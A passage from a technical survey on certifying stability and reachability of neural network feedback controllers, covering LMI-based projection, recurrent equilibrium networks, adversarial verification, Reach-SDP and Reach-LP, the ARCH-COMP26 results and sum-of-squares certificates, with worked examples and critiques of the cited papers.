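v(k) = C₂ξ(k) + D₃y(k), w(k) = φ(v(k))

Here y is the measurement. The substitution L = KQ no longer works directly, because LQ⁻¹ could respond to the angular velocity, which the controller cannot measure. Gu and colleagues keep the (transformed) weights as unknowns and use Q = P⁻¹, which leaves P itself as one of the nonlinear terms. For positive numbers,

1/q ≥ 2p − p²q

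because the right side is the tangent to 1/q at q = 1/p. The matrix version is Q⁻¹ ≥ 2P̄ − P̄QP̄, where P̄ is the Lyapunov matrix from the previous step. They put the right side in place of P and treat the multipliers in the same way. The result is an LMI in the weights, Q and the inverse multipliers. It is stricter than the original condition, so every controller that satisfies it is certified.

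Each round of training takes a gradient step towards higher reward, and a semidefinite program then finds the nearest certified weights. The tangent touches the curve at the previous certificate, so the previous controller is always in the program's feasible set and the program always has a solution. The feasible set may still be small. From K₁ above with the certificate diag(1/20, 1), a single projection cannot reach K₂.

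This method can use the global sector [0, 1] even for unstable plants, because the terms C₁ξ and D₂y still form a linear controller that can stabilize the plant when every neuron outputs zero. For linear plants, the guarantee therefore covers all starting states.

The pendulum controller has 16 internal states and 16 tanh neurons, which gives 833 weights and a program with 1,020 unknowns. Training ran for at most 1,000 rounds of 6,000 simulated steps each and finished in tens of minutes on a 36-core machine. In a separate timing test on the linearized pendulum, the projection increased the time per round by only a fraction.

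Gu and colleagues compare the method with plain policy gradient on two versions of the pendulum, a cart with a pole, a two-link pendulum, the car and the New England grid. Plain policy gradient ended with a lower reward than projection on the cart, the two-link pendulum and the grid, and needed more rounds on the others. Some of its trajectories also diverged in every task except the car.

The projected method has an advantage in this comparison because it uses the plant model and starts from a Lyapunov matrix from a conventional design method. On the cart, the car and the grid, it reached its best reward after a single projection, so most of the improvement there probably came from the model and not from learning.

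The pendulum certificates also prove less than the paper states. The condition requires V to shrink by a factor ρ² per step, but both pendulum tests use ρ = 1, so meeting the condition shows only that V never increases. In the nonlinear version, the sector bound on the sine holds only up to 1.4 rad, yet the theorem is stated to guarantee stability from any starting state. Setting ρ slightly below 1 would fix the first problem, and adding a condition that keeps the angle within 1.4 rad would fix the second. The other four tasks use ρ = 0.98 and linear models, so the theorem does prove convergence for them.

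### Networks that are stable for every choice of weights

A different approach removes the constraint from training altogether. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, construct a network (REN) that is contracting whatever numbers training chooses. In a REN, neurons may read each other's current outputs, so the outputs w solve an equation with w on both sides:

w = φ(D₁₁w + C₁x + D₁₂u + b)

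*Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021) gives the LMI that makes such a network contracting. With one state and no neurons, the network is ex(k+1) = fx(k), and the LMI requires the matrix with rows (2e − p, −f) and (−f, p) to be positive definite.

The training program avoids checking this condition by choosing any matrix X, computing XᵀX plus a small multiple of the identity, and reading e, f and p from the result. For example, if X has rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), then XᵀX has rows (1, 2) and (2, 5). Ignoring the small multiple of the identity, this gives p = 5, e = 3 and f = −2, so x(k+1) = −0.67x(k). No X can produce an unstable network, because the off-diagonal entry of a positive definite matrix, in this case −f, is smaller in magnitude than the average of the diagonal entries, which is e. *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025) calls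 this a direct parameterization, as opposed to a convex one, which keeps the certificate and the multipliers among the unknowns.

A contracting controller can still destabilize a plant. Suppose that a linear controller u = −0.7x already stabilizes the plant x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k) + d(k), and that a learned part adds −2x. The state is then multiplied by −1.5 at every step. The remedy is the one from the cart-pole example in the section on gain bounds: the learned part reads only the difference s = x − x̂ between the measurement and a model's prediction. With the model

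x̂(k+1) = 1.2x̂(k) + u(k) + (x(k) − x̂(k))

the difference obeys s(k+1) = 0.2s(k) + d(k), in which u does not appear. A learned part −2s therefore cannot feed back on itself, and neither can any REN in its place. This scheme is a Youla parameterization, after a 1976 result on linear controllers. Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Youla-REN*, combined it with RENs so that ordinary gradient methods can search for a policy.

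#### What the plant must satisfy

For a linear plant, the control input must be able to stabilize every unstable part, and the measurements must reveal each one. Barbara and colleagues prove that the scheme then produces only contracting loops with a finite Lipschitz constant, and that it can produce every such loop. For a nonlinear plant with incomplete measurements, they assume a base controller that already makes the loop contracting. They also assume that the observer, the model that predicts the measurements, is contracting and reproduces the plant exactly when there are no disturbances.

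Even these assumptions do not guarantee contraction. Their counterexample is the plant

x(k+1) = 0.5|x(k)| + u(k) + d(k)

with an observer that is the same equation without d, and the learned part u = min(2.5 − 5s, 0). Under the constant disturbance d = 2, a loop that starts at x = −1 and x̂ = 0 ends up cycling through about 6.3, −0.9 and −9.3. One that starts at x = 0 and x̂ = −1 settles at −1.44. The absolute value allows u to influence s, which creates a new feedback loop. The state stays bounded, however. Barbara and colleagues prove that disturbed trajectories converge to a tube around the undisturbed one, whose width is proportional to the disturbance.

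#### Learning close to the edge of stability

In one test, Barbara and colleagues use an unstable linear plant with two states and a noisy measurement of only one. The optimal controller has almost no stability margin, so good policies and unstable ones have similar weights. The researchers compare a REN that reads the prediction difference with one that reads the raw measurements, both added to the same base controller. Over ten runs, the first approached the optimal cost smoothly, while the second never came close to it. Some policies of the second type beat the base controller within the training horizon but diverged in longer simulations.

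In another task, the training objective penalizes only control effort. Doing nothing minimizes this objective but leaves the loop unstable. The REN reduced the effort considerably, and the loop still remained stable.

The guarantee covers all states of the model, so there is no certified region to compare. Training needs no semidefinite program, but the network must solve its equilibrium equation at every step, which Barbara and colleagues say can be slow for large networks. They measure training in epochs and give no computing times. On the uncertain cart-pole, recurrent networks with no base controller did not reliably learn to stabilize the loop. Those that beat the base controller reached a final cost similar to the REN's but took many more epochs.

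### Training against counterexamples

The third approach drops the LMI and lets the network and its certificate learn together. Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, certify dissipativity, a generalization of stability. It requires a storage function V such that

V(x(N)) − V(x(0)) ≤ s(d(0), e(0)) + … + s(d(N−1), e(N−1))

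for every N, where d is a disturbance, e is an output and s is a chosen function called the supply rate. The choice s = γ²|d|² − |e|² bounds the L2 gain by γ, and s = 0 says that V never increases. The state must also stay in the set V ≤ ρ.

The storage function is no longer purely quadratic:

V(x) = xᵀPx (1 + a tanh(ψ(x) − ψ(0)))

Here ψ is a neural network and a is 0.5 or 0.25, so V stays positive away from zero. At each training step, the program evaluates the conditions at random points and at counterexamples found by a gradient search for the worst violation. The loss penalizes violations at both kinds of points, as well as states near the edge that fall outside the set V ≤ ρ. After training, the verifier α,β-CROWN computes guaranteed bounds for the conditions over boxes of states and splits a box when the bound is too loose. It works with the actual sine, torque limit and activation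 functions, so only the unknown part of the plant needs a quadratic constraint.

Both tasks use the same pendulum as before, but with a third friction value, 0.1 Nms/rad, and a torque limit of 0.75 Nm. The controller has two internal states and eight ReLU neurons. In the gain task, a disturbance of up to 0.075 Nm acts on the pendulum, and γ is 100. In the stability task, the motor may deviate from the commanded torque by up to 25% at any moment. This is a sector bound, whereas the car's actuator had an energy bound. It allows for a motor that always delivers 75% of the commanded torque. At full command, such a motor produces 0.56 Nm, which is too little to push back a pendulum released from rest more than 50 degrees from upright.

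The table gives the certified areas in the plane of angle and speed, in rad²/s, and the total computing times in minutes.

| Method | Area, gain task | Time | Area, stability task | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMI | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| α,β-CROWN, no training | 8.2 | 9 | 6.0 | 21 |
| Storage function trained | 10.8 | 36 | 7.1 | 106 |
| Controller trained too | 12.5 | 32 | 8.1 | 115 |

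Most of the improvement comes from the verifier. With the controller and storage function unchanged, α,β-CROWN certifies 51 times the LMI's area in the gain task, and training adds another 52%. The LMI might do better if it also optimized P, which Junnarkar and colleagues fix at the value from the controller's design. A sharper verifier would add little. In the gain task, the certified area is 12.5, and the counterexample search found no violation up to an area of 13.1. Junnarkar and colleagues train for a large region and report no reward, so their results do not show how much performance is lost in exchange for the certificate.

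The areas are of projections, which give the larger of the two measures described in the section on the car. Because the controller measures both angle and speed, an engineer could choose a suitable initial internal state, but starting that state at zero may give a smaller region.

The gain bound is weak. With γ = 100, it allows a constant disturbance of 0.075 Nm to cause a root-mean-square deviation of 7.5 in angle and speed combined, so the proof that the state stays in the region is more informative. The verifier leaves out a neighbourhood of the equilibrium with a radius of about 0.03. The stability certificate therefore shows only that the pendulum comes close to upright, and the last part of its approach needs a separate local proof.

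### A guarantee that holds with a stated probability

All these certificates rest on a plant model. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee*, use only sampled trajectories. Their loop is random, and stability means that the expected squared size of the state tends to zero. They record M trajectories of T steps and average the quantity

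L(s(t+1)) − L(s(t)) + α₃c(s(t))

where s is now the state, c is its squared size, capped at c̄, and L is a learned Lyapunov function that is at most α₂c. If the average is at most −ε, their theorem says that the loop is stable with a probability of at least

1 − exp(−2M((ε − 2b₁T^(γ−1))/b₂)²)

Here b₁ = (α₂ + α₃)c̄ and b₂ = (2α₂ + α₃)c̄. γ is now a number between 0 and 1 that measures how slowly the distribution of states settles.

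This probabilistic claim is different from a certificate. A given loop is either stable or not, and the probability refers to the random draw of trajectories. The claim is meant to limit the risk that an unstable loop passes the test by luck, not to give the share of starting states that converge. The method needs no equations for the plant, but it assumes that the distribution of states settles at a known rate, which cannot be confirmed from a finite record.

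As printed, the theorem can never apply. Summing the quantity along a trajectory cancels all values of L except the first and last, so the average cannot be lower than −α₂c̄/T, and ε can be at most α₂c̄/T. But the theorem also requires ε to be at least b₁T^(γ−1), which is greater than (α₂ + α₃)c̄/T. In the paper's cart-pole test, where ε = 0.0001 and c̄ = 1,000, the theorem would require trajectories of at least 150,000 steps, but the test uses 250. A stronger assumption about how fast the distribution settles might repair the theorem. Even then, the final test would need fresh trajectories, because the algorithm trains on the same data that it uses to decide when to stop.

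In simulation, the method kept the cart near its target and the pole upright, while REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, left the cart off target and the pole swinging. Neither policy can meet the paper's definition of stability on this task, because the controller can only apply forces of −10, 0 or 10 N. When the pole is very close to upright, either push moves it away again, and with no force it falls.

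## Bounding where a double integrator and a quadrotor can go

The certificates so far, including invariant ellipsoids, which bound the state for all time, describe a loop's long-run behavior. Many safety requirements instead have a deadline. A reach-avoid problem specifies a set of starting states, a goal set that must contain the state after N steps, and a set of forbidden states for every step up to then.

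An engineer who had the exact reachable sets could check that the last one lies in the goal set and that none includes a forbidden state. Computing them is intractable for a network of realistic size, so the engineer instead computes a larger set that contains the exact one at each step. If the larger sets pass the check, the exact sets do too, but the loop may still be safe if they fail. *Reach-SDP* (Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) computes such sets for a linear plant controlled by a ReLU network. It solves a semidefinite program for each step and uses the resulting set as the starting set for the next.

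### Sets and neurons as quadratic inequalities

The method builds on Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, who append the constant 1 to the vector of signals. A quadratic expression can then also contain linear and constant terms, so it can describe sets as well as components. The ellipsoid |Ex + f| ≤ 1 satisfies

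μ(1 − |Ex + f|²) ≥ 0 for every μ ≥ 0

A polytope is a region bounded by flat facets, Hᵢx ≤ hᵢ. Inside it, every difference hᵢ − Hᵢx is nonnegative, and so is the product of any two of them. The solver can therefore use the fact that the sum of γᵢⱼ(hᵢ − Hᵢx)(hⱼ − Hⱼx) is nonnegative for any weights γᵢⱼ ≥ 0. For the interval from −1 to 1, multiplying 1 − x by 1 + x gives 1 − x² ≥ 0.

The linear terms also help with ReLU. The sector [0, 1] admits everything between two lines, whereas ReLU always lies on one of them. For a neuron with input v and output y, y = max(v, 0) holds exactly when

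y ≥ v, y ≥ 0 and y² = vy

The first two conditions exclude the reflection of ReLU through the origin, which a quadratic constraint without linear terms cannot do. The third is an equation, so its multiplier may have either sign. For every pair of neurons, including pairs in different layers, Fazlyab and colleagues add the slope bound that linked two neurons in the first section:

(yᵢ − yⱼ)² ≤ (yᵢ − yⱼ)(vᵢ − vⱼ)

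As in the method of Hashemi and colleagues, bounds on the neurons' inputs tighten the description by turning some of the inequalities into equations. The matrix that Fazlyab and colleagues print for this local case mistakenly omits the neurons' own multipliers from the block for the squared outputs, although the matrix for the global case includes them. An implementation needs them, because without them a negative multiplier can make the expression negative for a real ReLU, and the proof fails.

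### One matrix inequality per step

Let ξ be the vector that contains the state x, the outputs of all neurons, the control input u and the constant 1. The neurons' inputs are linear in ξ, and so is the next state, x⁺ = Ax + Bu + c. All the inequalities can therefore be written with this one vector. The candidate for the next set is also a quadratic inequality, this time on x⁺. Hu and colleagues require

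M_in + M_mid + M_out ≤ 0

where "≤ 0" means that the matrix has no positive eigenvalue. The term ξᵀM_inξ is the expression for the starting set, ξᵀM_midξ is the weighted sum for the neurons, and ξᵀM_outξ is at most zero exactly when x⁺ lies in the candidate set.

The proof uses the S-procedure again, but without a Lyapunov function. For any state in the starting set, let ξ collect the signals from running the network. Multiplying the matrix inequality by ξᵀ on the left and ξ on the right shows that the three expressions add up to at most zero. The first two are nonnegative because the state is in the starting set and the neurons are ReLUs. The third is therefore at most zero, so the next state lies in the candidate set.

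A loop with one neuron shows the calculation:

x(k+1) = x(k) − 0.5y(k), where y(k) = max(x(k), 0)

If x starts between −1 and 1, the next state lies between −1 and 0.5. For the upper limit, the weights 0.25 for the interval and 0.5 for y ≥ x give

0.25(1 − x²) + 0.5(y − x) + (x − 0.5y − 0.5) = −0.25(1 − x)²

The right side is never positive and the first two terms are never negative, so the third term, x(k+1) − 0.5, is at most zero. The lower limit has a similar proof, which also uses y² = xy. Both limits are exact here, but with more neurons the program usually loses some accuracy.

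### Input limits and the shape of the set

The loop clips the network's output π(x) to the range from u_min to u_max. Hu and colleagues write this as two more layers of ReLUs:

z = max(π(x) − u_min, 0) + u_min

u = u_max − max(u_max − z, 0)

With limits of −1 and 1, an output of 1.7 passes through the first layer unchanged and becomes 1 in the second. An output of −3 becomes −1 in the first layer and passes through the second unchanged. The pendulum's torque limit had the same form, and here too, relaxing the two extra ReLUs can loosen the result.

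For a polytope, the analyst chooses the directions of the facets in advance. For each facet aᵀx⁺ ≤ b, a separate semidefinite program finds the smallest b it can certify. For an ellipsoid |Ex⁺ + f| ≤ 1, one program finds the shape, centre and size together by minimizing −log det E, which minimizes the volume. The original condition is nonlinear in E because it contains EᵀE, but a Schur complement turns it into an LMI.

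A polytope can fit the true set closely if its facet directions suit that set. In the plane, eight directions cover the two axes and the two diagonals. The same pattern in six dimensions requires 72 facets, and so 72 programs per step, while an ellipsoid requires one. Hu and colleagues use polytopes for their two-state example and ellipsoids for the six-state one.

### The double integrator

The first plant has a position x₁ and a speed x₂, and its input is an acceleration:

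x₁(k+1) = x₁(k) + x₂(k) + 0.5u(k)

x₂(k+1) = x₂(k) + u(k)

Each step lasts one second. The position must stay within 5 of the origin and the speed within 1, and the input is limited to [−1, 1]. The network has layers of 10 and 5 ReLU neurons and was trained on 2,420 samples to imitate a model predictive controller.

The loop starts with a position between 2.5 and 3 and a velocity between −0.25 and 0.25. After six steps, both must lie between −0.25 and 0.25. This deadline leaves some room, because the fastest possible stop at the origin from position 3 at rest takes four steps and reaches the maximum permitted speed.

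Hu and colleagues use eight facet directions to prove that the loop meets the goal and respects the limits. This requires solving 48 semidefinite programs, eight for each of the six steps. The programs are small, since ξ has 20 entries and the neurons have at most 187 multipliers. The plotted polytopes closely follow the exact reachable sets. Hu and colleagues give no computing times.

### The quadrotor

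The second plant is a quadrotor with three positions and three velocities as its states. Its accelerations are

v̇x = g tan θ, v̇y = −g tan φ, v̇z = τ − g

where θ is the pitch angle, φ the roll angle, τ the thrust and g the gravitational acceleration. These equations are nonlinear in the angles. Hu and colleagues make the model linear by treating tan θ and tan φ themselves as the inputs. The limit of 20 degrees on each angle then becomes a limit of 0.364 on its tangent, so the clipping layers still work. But the model assumes that the quadrotor can tilt instantly. A real one has to rotate first, and the certificate does not account for the delay.

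The network has two layers of 32 ReLU neurons and was trained on 4,531 samples from a nonlinear model predictive controller. The starting set is an ellipsoid around the position (4.7, 4.7, 3), with semi-axes of 5 cm for position and 1 cm/s for velocity. The quadrotor initially flies at 0.95 m/s towards a boundary at x = 5. After ten steps of 0.1 seconds, it should be in a box with x between 3.7 and 4.1, y between 2.5 and 3.5, and z between 1.2 and 2.6. For this network, ξ has 77 entries and there are up to 2,625 multipliers, most of them for pairs of neurons.

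Hu and colleagues report that the ellipsoids verify the whole specification, but the printed numbers are inconsistent. The state constraints limit each velocity to 1 m/s, yet the quadrotor has to travel at least 1.15 m in one second to get from y = 4.7 ± 0.05 m to y = 3.5 m. The certificate can therefore cover at most the goal and the position limits. Hu and colleagues may not have checked the velocities, since their plots show only the limit x ≤ 5, or one of the numbers may be a misprint.

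The sets also bound the state only at the ten sampling times. A quadrotor flying at about 1 m/s moves around 10 cm between samples, and an engineer can allow for this by enlarging the forbidden sets a little. The double integrator has one-second steps, and the distance it moves between samples is large compared with the goal set.

### Why the sets grow from step to step

Each step propagates the whole computed set, including states the loop can never reach, and then adds its own error.

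Some of this error comes from the shape used to enclose the set and would occur even without a network. Suppose a two-state plant rotates its state by 45 degrees about the origin at every step, starting in the square |x₁| ≤ 1, |x₂| ≤ 1. If the analyst records only the range of each coordinate, the computed set after one step is a box with half-width √2, because it has to contain a square standing on its corner. Each later step rotates the new box and multiplies its half-width by √2. After eight steps the computed box has a half-width of 16, while the true set is the original square again. The eight facet directions used for the double integrator remove this error, because the rotated square's facets face along the diagonals, which are among those directions.

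The network adds a second kind of error. A larger set gives the neurons wider input intervals, so fewer neurons have inputs of known sign and the inequalities describe them less accurately. A strongly contracting loop can shrink old errors faster than new ones appear. Otherwise the sets eventually become useless.

Splitting the starting set reduces both kinds of error. The analyst divides the set into cells, follows each cell through all N steps and takes the union of the results. In the turning example, using 16 square cells reduces the half-width after eight steps from 16 to 4.75. Each cell still grows by a factor of 16, but it starts a quarter as wide as the full set, and the method computes its centre exactly.

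The computation needed for splitting rises quickly with the number of uncertain states. Dividing each coordinate into four intervals gives 16 cells for two states, 4,096 for six and almost 17 million for twelve. Splitting therefore works best with a fast method for each cell, even if that method is less accurate.

### Linear bounds in place of the semidefinite program

*Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2021) proposes such a method, Reach-LP. It uses CROWN, an algorithm that passes linear bounds through a network layer by layer. For all states in the current set, CROWN gives a lower and an upper bound on each control input, both linear functions of the state. To bound how far the next set extends in a given direction, Reach-LP substitutes into the dynamics whichever bound on each input pushes the state further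 that way. The result is a linear function of the current state, which a linear program maximizes over the current set.

The loop from the first section, x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) − 0.7 tanh(x(k)), shows why the bounds should depend on the state. For initial states between 1 and 2, its true reachable set after one step was the interval from 0.67 to 1.73. A cruder method would bound the control input only between −0.67 and −0.53 and combine either extreme with any state, which gives 0.53 to 1.87. Reach-LP bounds tanh between its chord over the interval and a tangent, here at the midpoint, and obtains 0.63 to 1.73.

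A second step gives 0.30 to 1.41, while the true set runs from 0.39 to 1.41. The lower end is off by 0.09, of which about 0.03 carries over from the first step and 0.07 is new. Splitting the starting interval at 1.5 reduces the total error to 0.025.

Everett and colleagues compared their method with their own implementation of Reach-SDP on the double integrator. The network had two layers of five ReLU neurons each, and the loop ran for five steps. In the table, the excess area is the area of the computed set divided by the area of the smallest box around sampled states, minus 1.

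| Method | Time (s) | Excess area |
|---|---|---|
| Reach-SDP | 20.31 | 206 |
| Reach-LP | 0.63 | 848 |
| Reach-SDP, 16 cells | 347.14 | 19.35 |
| Reach-LP, 16 cells | 9.87 | 19.87 |

The headline result, bounds 10 times tighter in half the time, compares Reach-LP with splitting (the last row) to Reach-SDP without it (the first row). A figure caption in the paper swaps the two factors. Without splitting, the semidefinite program is four times as accurate as the linear one and takes 32 times as long. With 16 cells each, it is only 3% more accurate and takes 35 times as long, so splitting removes almost all of its accuracy advantage on this small plant.

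Despite the large ratios, every method except Reach-LP without splitting proved that the loop reaches the goal set, which has an area of 0.25. If the error of 206 refers to the last step, the box around the samples has an area of at most 0.0012. By then the loop has brought the trajectories so close together that even a set 207 times larger than the box fits inside the goal set.

Reach-LP also scales better to deep networks. With ten layers of five neurons, it took less than 0.75 seconds, while Reach-SDP took more than 800. On the six-state quadrotor model, Reach-LP computed boxes for 12 steps in 4.89 seconds, with or without bounded sensor noise and disturbances. Reach-SDP as published does not cover noise.

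A journal version, Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, replaces the linear program with a formula. If the set is a box with centre x̊ and half-widths εᵢ, the maximum of a linear function m₁x₁ + … + mₙxₙ + d is

m₁x̊₁ + … + mₙx̊ₙ + d + ε₁|m₁| + … + εₙ|mₙ|

The bounds are the same, but the computation is about ten times faster. Everett and colleagues report that this speedup, combined with better splitting, reduces conservatism fivefold compared with Reach-SDP and takes 1/150 of the computing time.

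One of the new splitting rules simulates random trajectories and repeatedly halves the cell whose computed set extends furthest beyond the samples. Once a cell's sets lie within the range of the samples at every step, splitting it further cannot reduce the overall range, so the rule stops splitting it. The rule uses the simulations only to choose which cells to split, and the proof does not depend on them.

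### The 2026 competition

The ARCH workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems holds an annual friendly competition with a category for neural network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, which compared four tools on 12 benchmarks using the same server. Most of the plants are nonlinear and run in continuous time, and the networks have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers.

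CORA tracks polynomial zonotopes, which are sets formed by applying polynomials to a cube. CROWN-Reach combines CROWN's linear bounds for the network with Taylor models of the plant's behavior, where a Taylor model is a polynomial with an interval for the error. JuliaReach also uses Taylor models for the plant but represents the network's outputs by zonotopes, which are sums of line segments. immrax works with intervals, polytopes and CROWN bounds. None of the four tool descriptions mentions semidefinite programming.

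CROWN-Reach settled 10 of the 12 benchmarks, CORA 9 and JuliaReach 8. A case also counts as settled if a tool finds a trajectory that violates the requirement, as the tools did for the airplane benchmark. The table gives times in seconds for some of the cases. "Open" means the tool reached no answer, and a dash means it reported no result.

| Case | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
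| Car following another car | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Cart with a rotating weight, ReLU network | 9.0 | 2.9 | 66 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" network | open | 67 | 825 |
| Quadrotor with 12 states | 33 | 3,466 | open |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard training | 412 | 135 | open |
| Same robot, robust training | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| Spacecraft docking | open | – | open |

This quadrotor problem is harder than Hu and colleagues' because the model includes rotation, which introduces sines and cosines. CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 cells. JuliaReach proved the requirement only for a starting set a hundred times narrower in each of the six uncertain coordinates.

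The two robot networks perform the same task, but the second was trained on whole sets of perturbed states instead of single states. CORA verified the second network about 180 times faster than the first, and CROWN-Reach needed 25 cells for it instead of 640. Training can thus make a network easier to verify with these tools too, as it did with the certificates in the previous section.

Two benchmarks remain without a full solution. In the cart-pole benchmark, the controller updates every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, so the error can grow over 500 steps. Only CORA produced a proof, and only for a starting set shrunk to 40% of its width in each of four coordinates, which leaves 2.6% of the volume. In the docking benchmark, simulations appear stable, but CORA's computed set grows out of control. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of this benchmark to its nonlinear safety limit,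 which lets the spacecraft fly faster when it is further from its target.

immrax reported on only six cases, and it treats the network as if it acted continuously instead of at fixed intervals. This changes the problem. The single pendulum meets its requirement with a controller that updates every 0.05 seconds, as the other three tools proved, but violates it in immrax's version.

Reach-SDP would not work on most of these benchmarks because it needs a linear plant. The docking plant is linear, but its network has two layers of 256 neurons. With one multiplier for each pair of neurons, each semidefinite program would have more than 130,000 unknowns. The analyst could leave out the multipliers for most pairs, but the computed reachable sets would be larger.

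### Tighter inequalities for the same program

Semidefinite methods can still compete on accuracy. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (Khalife, Farhood and Garoche, 2026) improves the inequalities that describe the activation function and leaves the rest of the program unchanged. The usual inequalities for tanh are the global sector [0, 1] and the bound y² ≤ 1. At an input of 1, they allow any output from 0 to 1, although the true value is 0.76.

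New inequalities come from samples. A small optimization program searches for a quadratic function that is positive at points on the curve and negative at chosen points beside it. Because this checks only finitely many points, a second program must prove that the function is nonnegative on the whole curve. It replaces tanh with polynomials of known maximum error and searches for a sum-of-squares proof, the subject of the next section. The final description has nine inequalities per neuron and holds for inputs between −20 and 20.

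Khalife and colleagues tested the description on random tanh networks with two outputs, without a plant. The table shows their results for networks with 40 inputs and six layers, averaged over 100 networks of each size. Output range widths are given relative to those from the new inequalities.

| Method | Width, 16 neurons per layer | Time (s) | Width, 64 neurons per layer | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
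| New inequalities | – | 6.3 | – | 378 |
| Usual pair | +93% | 0.8 | +84% | 17.6 |
| NNV | +61% | 1.6 | +88% | 22.3 |
| α-CROWN | −14% | 22.4 | +25% | 21.7 |
| CORA | +10% | 0.03 | +29% | 0.12 |

α-CROWN, a version of CROWN that optimizes its linear bounds, ran on a graphics processor and the other methods on a desktop computer, so the times are only roughly comparable. The comparison with the usual pair also favours the new inequalities somewhat, because an analyst would normally use local sectors.

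In the 378 seconds that the semidefinite program takes for the larger network, CORA could process about 3,000 cells. For a plant with two states, that allows more than 50 intervals per coordinate, and splitting would probably easily beat the semidefinite program. With 40 inputs, halving the ranges of just 12 of them would take 4,096 cells, so a tight bound in a single pass is much more valuable.

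The description of a single ReLU is already exact, so Khalife and colleagues improve the constraints that link neurons. They apply Vahedi Noori and colleagues' constraints for repeated ReLUs to blocks of up to ten neurons and compute tighter input ranges one layer at a time. On ACAS Xu, a standard set of networks for aircraft collision avoidance, their output ranges are about a quarter as wide as α-CROWN's. Each bound takes 258 seconds, not counting the layer-by-layer computation, while α-CROWN needs 3.1 seconds for a whole network.

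These tests all cover only the network's output, not the closed loop. The new inequalities could go directly into the matrix M_mid of Reach-SDP, but it is hard to predict how long a closed loop would then take. Khalife and colleagues report 0.08 seconds per bound for an aircraft controller with 27 inputs and two layers of 64 tanh neurons. Their random networks with the same layers took about 3 to 4 seconds per bound, and they do not explain the difference. Ten steps of a six-state loop with box-shaped sets require 120 bounds, which for a network of this size would take about ten seconds at the faster rate and six to eight minutes at the slower one.

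## Polynomial certificates for the same kind of loop

Khalife and colleagues use sums of squares to prove inequalities about a single activation function. The same tool can prove that a whole loop is stable. The aim is still to find a function V that decreases at every step, but V may now be a polynomial of higher degree, and the multipliers may be polynomials instead of numbers. Polynomial equations and inequalities replace the sectors.

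### One ReLU neuron, described in two ways

Let v be the input of a ReLU neuron and y its output. The sector [0, 1] requires

y(v − y) ≥ 0

while the exact description, familiar from Reach-SDP, is

y ≥ 0, y ≥ v and y(y − v) = 0

At v = 1 the sector admits y = 0.5, because 0.5 × 0.5 is positive. The exact description excludes this pair, since 0.5 is less than 1 and the product in the equation is −0.25 instead of zero.

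The difference can decide whether a proof exists at all. Take the loop

x(k+1) = −2x(k) + 2.25y(k), where y(k) = max(x(k), 0)

The loop multiplies a negative state by −2 and a positive one by 0.25, so from −1 it moves to 2, then to 0.5, and converges to zero. The sector also allows y = 0 at positive states, which would make the state double in magnitude at every step. So no certificate can rely on the sector alone, even on a shorter interval around zero. No function px² works either, because it quadruples when the state moves from −1 to 2.

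A function that also depends on the neuron's output does work:

V = x² + 4(y − x)²

It equals x² at positive states and 5x² at negative ones. To prove that it decreases, write a = y and b = y − x, and let b⁺ be the value of b one step later. The exact description says that a, b and b⁺ are nonnegative and that ab = 0. Using the same equation at the next step, we get

V(k) − V(k+1) = (15/16)a² + b² + b⁺(a + 8b)

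No term on the right can be negative, so V falls by at least 15/16 of x² per step from every starting state. In *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, Korda (2021) searches for functions like V, which are piecewise polynomials in x because the neuron outputs have kinks.

### From positivity to a semidefinite program

A polynomial is a sum of squares if it equals q₁² + … + qₘ² for some polynomials q₁, …, qₘ. It is then nonnegative everywhere. Consider x⁴ − x² + 1. With the vector z = (1, x, x²), it equals zᵀGz for every matrix G with rows

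(1, 0, −t), (0, 2t − 1, 0) and (−t, 0, 1)

because the terms with t cancel. If G has no negative eigenvalue for some t, the polynomial is a sum of squares. This holds for t between 0.5 and 1, and t = 1 gives (x² − 1)² + x². The search for t is an LMI, and it remains one if the polynomial's coefficients are unknown too.

For a loop, the program looks for V and multipliers such that

V(k) − V(k+1) − |x(k)|² = s₀ + Σ sᵢgᵢ + Σ tⱼhⱼ

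Here the conditions gᵢ ≥ 0 and hⱼ = 0 describe the plant and the neurons at both steps. Each s is an unknown sum of squares, and each t is an unknown polynomial that may have either sign. This is the S-procedure with polynomial multipliers, so V falls by at least |x(k)|² wherever the conditions hold. A second condition of the same form makes V nonnegative.

The method can miss valid proofs because some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares (Cunis, *Nonlinear Sum-of-squares Optimization*). A higher degree gives the program more polynomials to choose from but makes it much larger. A loop with two states and 12 neurons needs at least 26 variables, because the neuron outputs count at both the current and next steps. The matrix for s₀ then has 27 rows for degree 2, 378 for degree 4 and 3,654 for degree 6.

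At degree 2 the method can handle hundreds of neurons. Korda tested it on random linear plants with ReLU networks that had one hidden layer. The table gives solver times on a laptop, in seconds.

| Neurons | 10 states | 20 states | 30 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 1.38 |
| 100 | 1.20 | 10.95 | 15.41 |
| 200 | 3.85 | 31.77 | 59.42 |
| 500 | 59.04 | – | – |

A dash means that the modelling software needed more than two hours to set up the program, and the other times exclude this setup. A network with 30 layers of 20 neurons took 16.2 seconds for ten states. The program certified every stable loop that the random procedure produced. However, all these plants were stable without control, so the experiment does not show how well the method works when the network has to stabilize the plant.

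### Bounds or a substitute for tanh

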